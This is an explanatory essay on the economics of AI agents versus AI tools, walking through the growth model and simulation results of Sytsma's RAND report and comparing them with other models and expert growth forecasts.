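A country in which nobody used AI agents would give up whatever those agents could have produced. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates that loss by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045, both deliberate extremes rather than forecasts. In "Tool World", AI assists people but never works on its own. In "Agent World", AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many copies as their hardware allows.

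### Adding AI to the workforce

In Tool World, only people work:

Y = K^α (A·L)^(1−α)

Agent World adds AI labor:

Y = K^α [A(L + ω·L_AI)]^(1−α)

Y is the economy's output (GDP), K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes every worker more productive. The exponent α, 0.35 in the simulations, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. L_AI is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do.

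Suppose capital and technology stay fixed, α is 1/3, and AI labor (ω·L_AI) equals human labor. The total amount of labor doubles, and output rises by 59%:

2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59

Output less than doubles because twice as much labor has to share the same buildings and machines. For the same reason, an extra worker adds 21% less than before (1.59 / 2 ≈ 0.79). If wages follow what workers add, people earn less even though the economy produces more, until more capital or better technology makes up the difference.

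The number of agents grows with computing capital, K_c:

L_AI = χ·K_c

χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Sytsma assumes that hardware prices fall by 15% a year, and that from some point between 2026 and 2030 cheaper hardware also raises χ, because agents start to help create more agents. In the most extreme case, when the price of hardware falls tenfold, each unit runs ten times as many agents. The same money also buys ten times as many units, so it pays for 100 times as many agents as before.

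AI also speeds up research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World each AI researcher does the work of one to 20 people. Tool World's AI raises output only by speeding up research, so a tool that helps a nurse, a programmer or the appliance distributor's logistics manager do a better job adds nothing to output.

### What the simulations found

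Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from a range.

| Result | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, with a median gap of 2.6 points. Its output in 2045 averages 3.55 times Tool World's. (The report's own summaries round this to "three times", "3.6 times" and "nearly four times".)

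That average overstates the gap in a typical run. In the median run, Agent World grows 4.6% a year and is 2.46 times as large after 20 years, while Tool World grows 2.0% a year and is 1.49 times as large. Agent World therefore ends up only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World. A few explosive runs pull up the average, because in some of them Agent World's output is several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average of all 1,000 runs.

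Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. This happens when hardware is scarce and agents are inefficient.

The size of the gap depends most on χ and on the share of GDP invested in computing hardware, and both are largely guesses. The range for χ spans a factor of 1,000. The range for hardware investment runs from 0.3% of GDP, close to recent spending, to 10%, about as much as all US state and local governments spend.

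### Assumptions behind the gap

Agent World's lead follows partly from the model's assumptions. Sytsma calls it unsurprising, since the model ties Tool World's growth to the size of the human population but doesn't limit Agent World's growth that way.

The model probably also understates what tools can do. If they made every worker 10% more productive, output would rise by 6.4% (1.1^0.65), twice the gain from AI in Tool World by 2045. Programmers with an early code-suggestion tool completed 26% more tasks, so 10% seems plausible, at least for office work. But including this gain would only reduce the average ratio from 3.55 to about 3.3. Tool World is also much narrower than Max Tegmark's version of tool AI, which allows self-driving cars. This model counts a car that replaces its driver as AI labor.

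The model's assumptions about agents, by contrast, are generous. Each agent is at least as productive as one person and up to as productive as ten, although Sytsma accepts that existing systems may be less productive than one person. On the freelance projects described earlier, the best agent's work was acceptable less than a sixth of the time.

The model also treats people and agents as perfect substitutes, which matters a great deal when there are many agents. Suppose human and AI labor both start at 1 and AI labor rises to 100. With perfect substitution, total labor rises from 2 to 101, about fiftyfold. If they complement each other, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Amdahl's law applies again, and the combined input rises only from 1 to 1.98. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes growth models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which hard-to-automate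 tasks hold back growth in this way. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of current AI suggest it complements human labor, in which case growth in Agent World would probably be much lower.

Finally, Agent World has no accidents, mass unemployment or political backlash, and its agents reliably do what people want. Critics of agents dispute these assumptions. The model estimates what people would gain if everything went well, so it can't show whether agents are worth the risk.

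The benefits are also concentrated in economies where agents make up most of the researchers. Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045 where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, but the difference is small where they make up less than a quarter. This suggests that a ban on AI that can run research without people would reduce growth far more than a ban on agents that rebook freight. This evidence is weak, though, because the runs with the most AI researchers presumably also have the cheapest and most plentiful AI workers.

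### How much safety would have to be worth

Sytsma also calculates how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. Sytsma first finds the guaranteed output that a planner would accept in place of each world's uncertain results, then calculates the percentage by which Tool World's figure would have to rise to match Agent World's.

A planner with little aversion to risk would need Tool World to deliver 23% more, worth 2.8 times annual GDP, while a very risk-averse planner would need 10% more, worth 1.2 times annual GDP. The risk-averse planner needs less because Agent World's biggest gains occur in a few lucky runs, and such a planner gives those runs little weight. No run contains a catastrophe, so the planner's risk aversion does not reflect fear of one.

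The amounts are total costs for the period to 2045, not annual costs. At the model's discount rate of 8% a year, Tool World's output over that period is worth about 12 times 2025 GDP, and 10% of that is about 1.2 times 2025 GDP.

Sytsma puts 1.2 times US GDP at about $32 trillion and considers this a low bar if agents could cause human extinction. A rough calculation supports that view. At a hypothetical $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a ban that prevented a 1% chance of losing them all would be worth $34 trillion, slightly more than the lower threshold. Preventing a 2.2% chance would be worth about $75 trillion, the upper threshold.

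If Agent World keeps its lead after 2045, counting the later years raises Sytsma's estimate of the loss to 2.4 to 7.7 times annual GDP and the break-even chance of extinction to between about 2% and 6%. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller than that, or that a ban would do little to reduce it, could accept these figures and still favor agents.

An economy could also delay agents instead of forgoing them. Sytsma estimates that if agents became able to multiply themselves one year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60% of annual GDP in the median run. This is too high, because the calculation moves all of the economy's growth forward by a year, including growth unrelated to AI. The same method would show a gain of about 20% of GDP for an economy that grew 2% a year without any agents.

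### Models that separate automation from assistance

Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out, so few models compare AI tools with AI agents directly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) comes closest. In its model, people run into problems of varying difficulty at work, and those who can't solve a problem ask someone more knowledgeable. Autonomous AI can do the work or give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise.

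Total output is higher with autonomous AI because it can do everything that AI limited to giving advice can do, and more. But the least knowledgeable people gain more from AI that only advises, because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable prefer autonomous AI, which takes over routine work and lets them apply their expertise more widely. A rule that allowed only advice could therefore lower a country's total output while making many of its workers better off.

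Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put numbers on a similar choice. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells agents. In the middle of their three scenarios for 2030, AI could help with 30% of the economy's tasks and people use it for 40% of those. It cuts the cost of each such task by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. Labor earns 60% of income, so productivity rises by roughly 3%:

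0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

This gain is the same whether AI does the task alone or helps a worker do it, because it depends only on the cost saving. But GDP rises more with automation. Automated tasks run on capital, so companies invest in more of it, and the people who used to do those tasks can produce something else. The table applies the paper's approximate formula to different shares of automation, with the scenario's other numbers unchanged.

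| Share of AI use that automates | Approximate rise in GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 75% (the paper's assumption) | 9% |
| All | 10% |

The paper's full simulation gives 8.3% for the 75% case. In this model, an economy that used AI only to assist people would keep more than half of the gain, a far better result than in Tool World. The results differ mainly because Korinek and colleagues assume that assistance makes ordinary work more productive. Their simulation also ends in 2030 and omits the feedback through which AI research could speed up automation, so agents have less opportunity to outperform assistive AI.

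The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that assistance and automation cut costs equally per task. If assistance saved half as much as automation, the 5% would fall to about 2.5%. Assistance here also includes AI that drafts a report or writes part of a program, so an economy with only predictors might save even less.

### From 0.1% to 30% a year

Forecasts of AI's total effect on growth differ far more than these models do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. If the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, after ten years it would be 1% larger than without AI under the lowest forecast and about 13 times as large under the highest.

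AI Frontiers attributes the spread in forecasts to disagreements about which tasks AI can do, how much regulation and old habits slow its adoption, and whether it can automate innovation. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to affect only about 5% of output and to add roughly 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In the most optimistic forecasts, AI researchers multiply faster than new ideas become harder to find. Korinek and colleagues cover much of the range with one model, which projects growth in 2030 of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4%, depending on the scenario.

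Most experts expect growth near the low end. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, people with excellent forecasting records and the general public. The median respondent in each group predicted growth of 2.5% a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, well below the 4.6% of Sytsma's median Agent World. The survey ended in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect later progress in AI.

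However, Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Faster progress might therefore not bring their forecasts much closer together. The survey also covered AI's abilities, not whether people would let it act alone, so it doesn't show how much growth a ban on agents would prevent.

### Why national growth doesn't predict a company's sales

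Neither growth model includes a company that sells AI. In Sytsma's model, anyone who buys hardware gets agents. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets, which pass the savings on to customers, workers and owners of capital. In the earlier example, where AI labor equals human labor, payments for AI labor come to a third of GDP. The model doesn't divide that money among chipmakers, data centers and AI developers.

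A small effect on growth can also support a large business. Sytsma's dollar figures imply US GDP of about $27 trillion in 2025, which would reach about $39 trillion by 2045 without AI. Tool World's extra 3% would then be worth nearly $1.2 trillion a year. If sellers of AI tools captured 5% of that, they would earn almost $60 billion a year, about the same as the high estimate of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from agents today.

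In most simulations, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead, but an AI developer has to pay for its computing now.

The models compare economies in which everyone follows the same rule. A company that sold only predictions while its rivals sold agents would still be in something like Agent World, and would lose customers to those rivals. If the law banned agents for everyone, the economy might grow more slowly, but the same company would no longer face competition from agents and could easily earn more.
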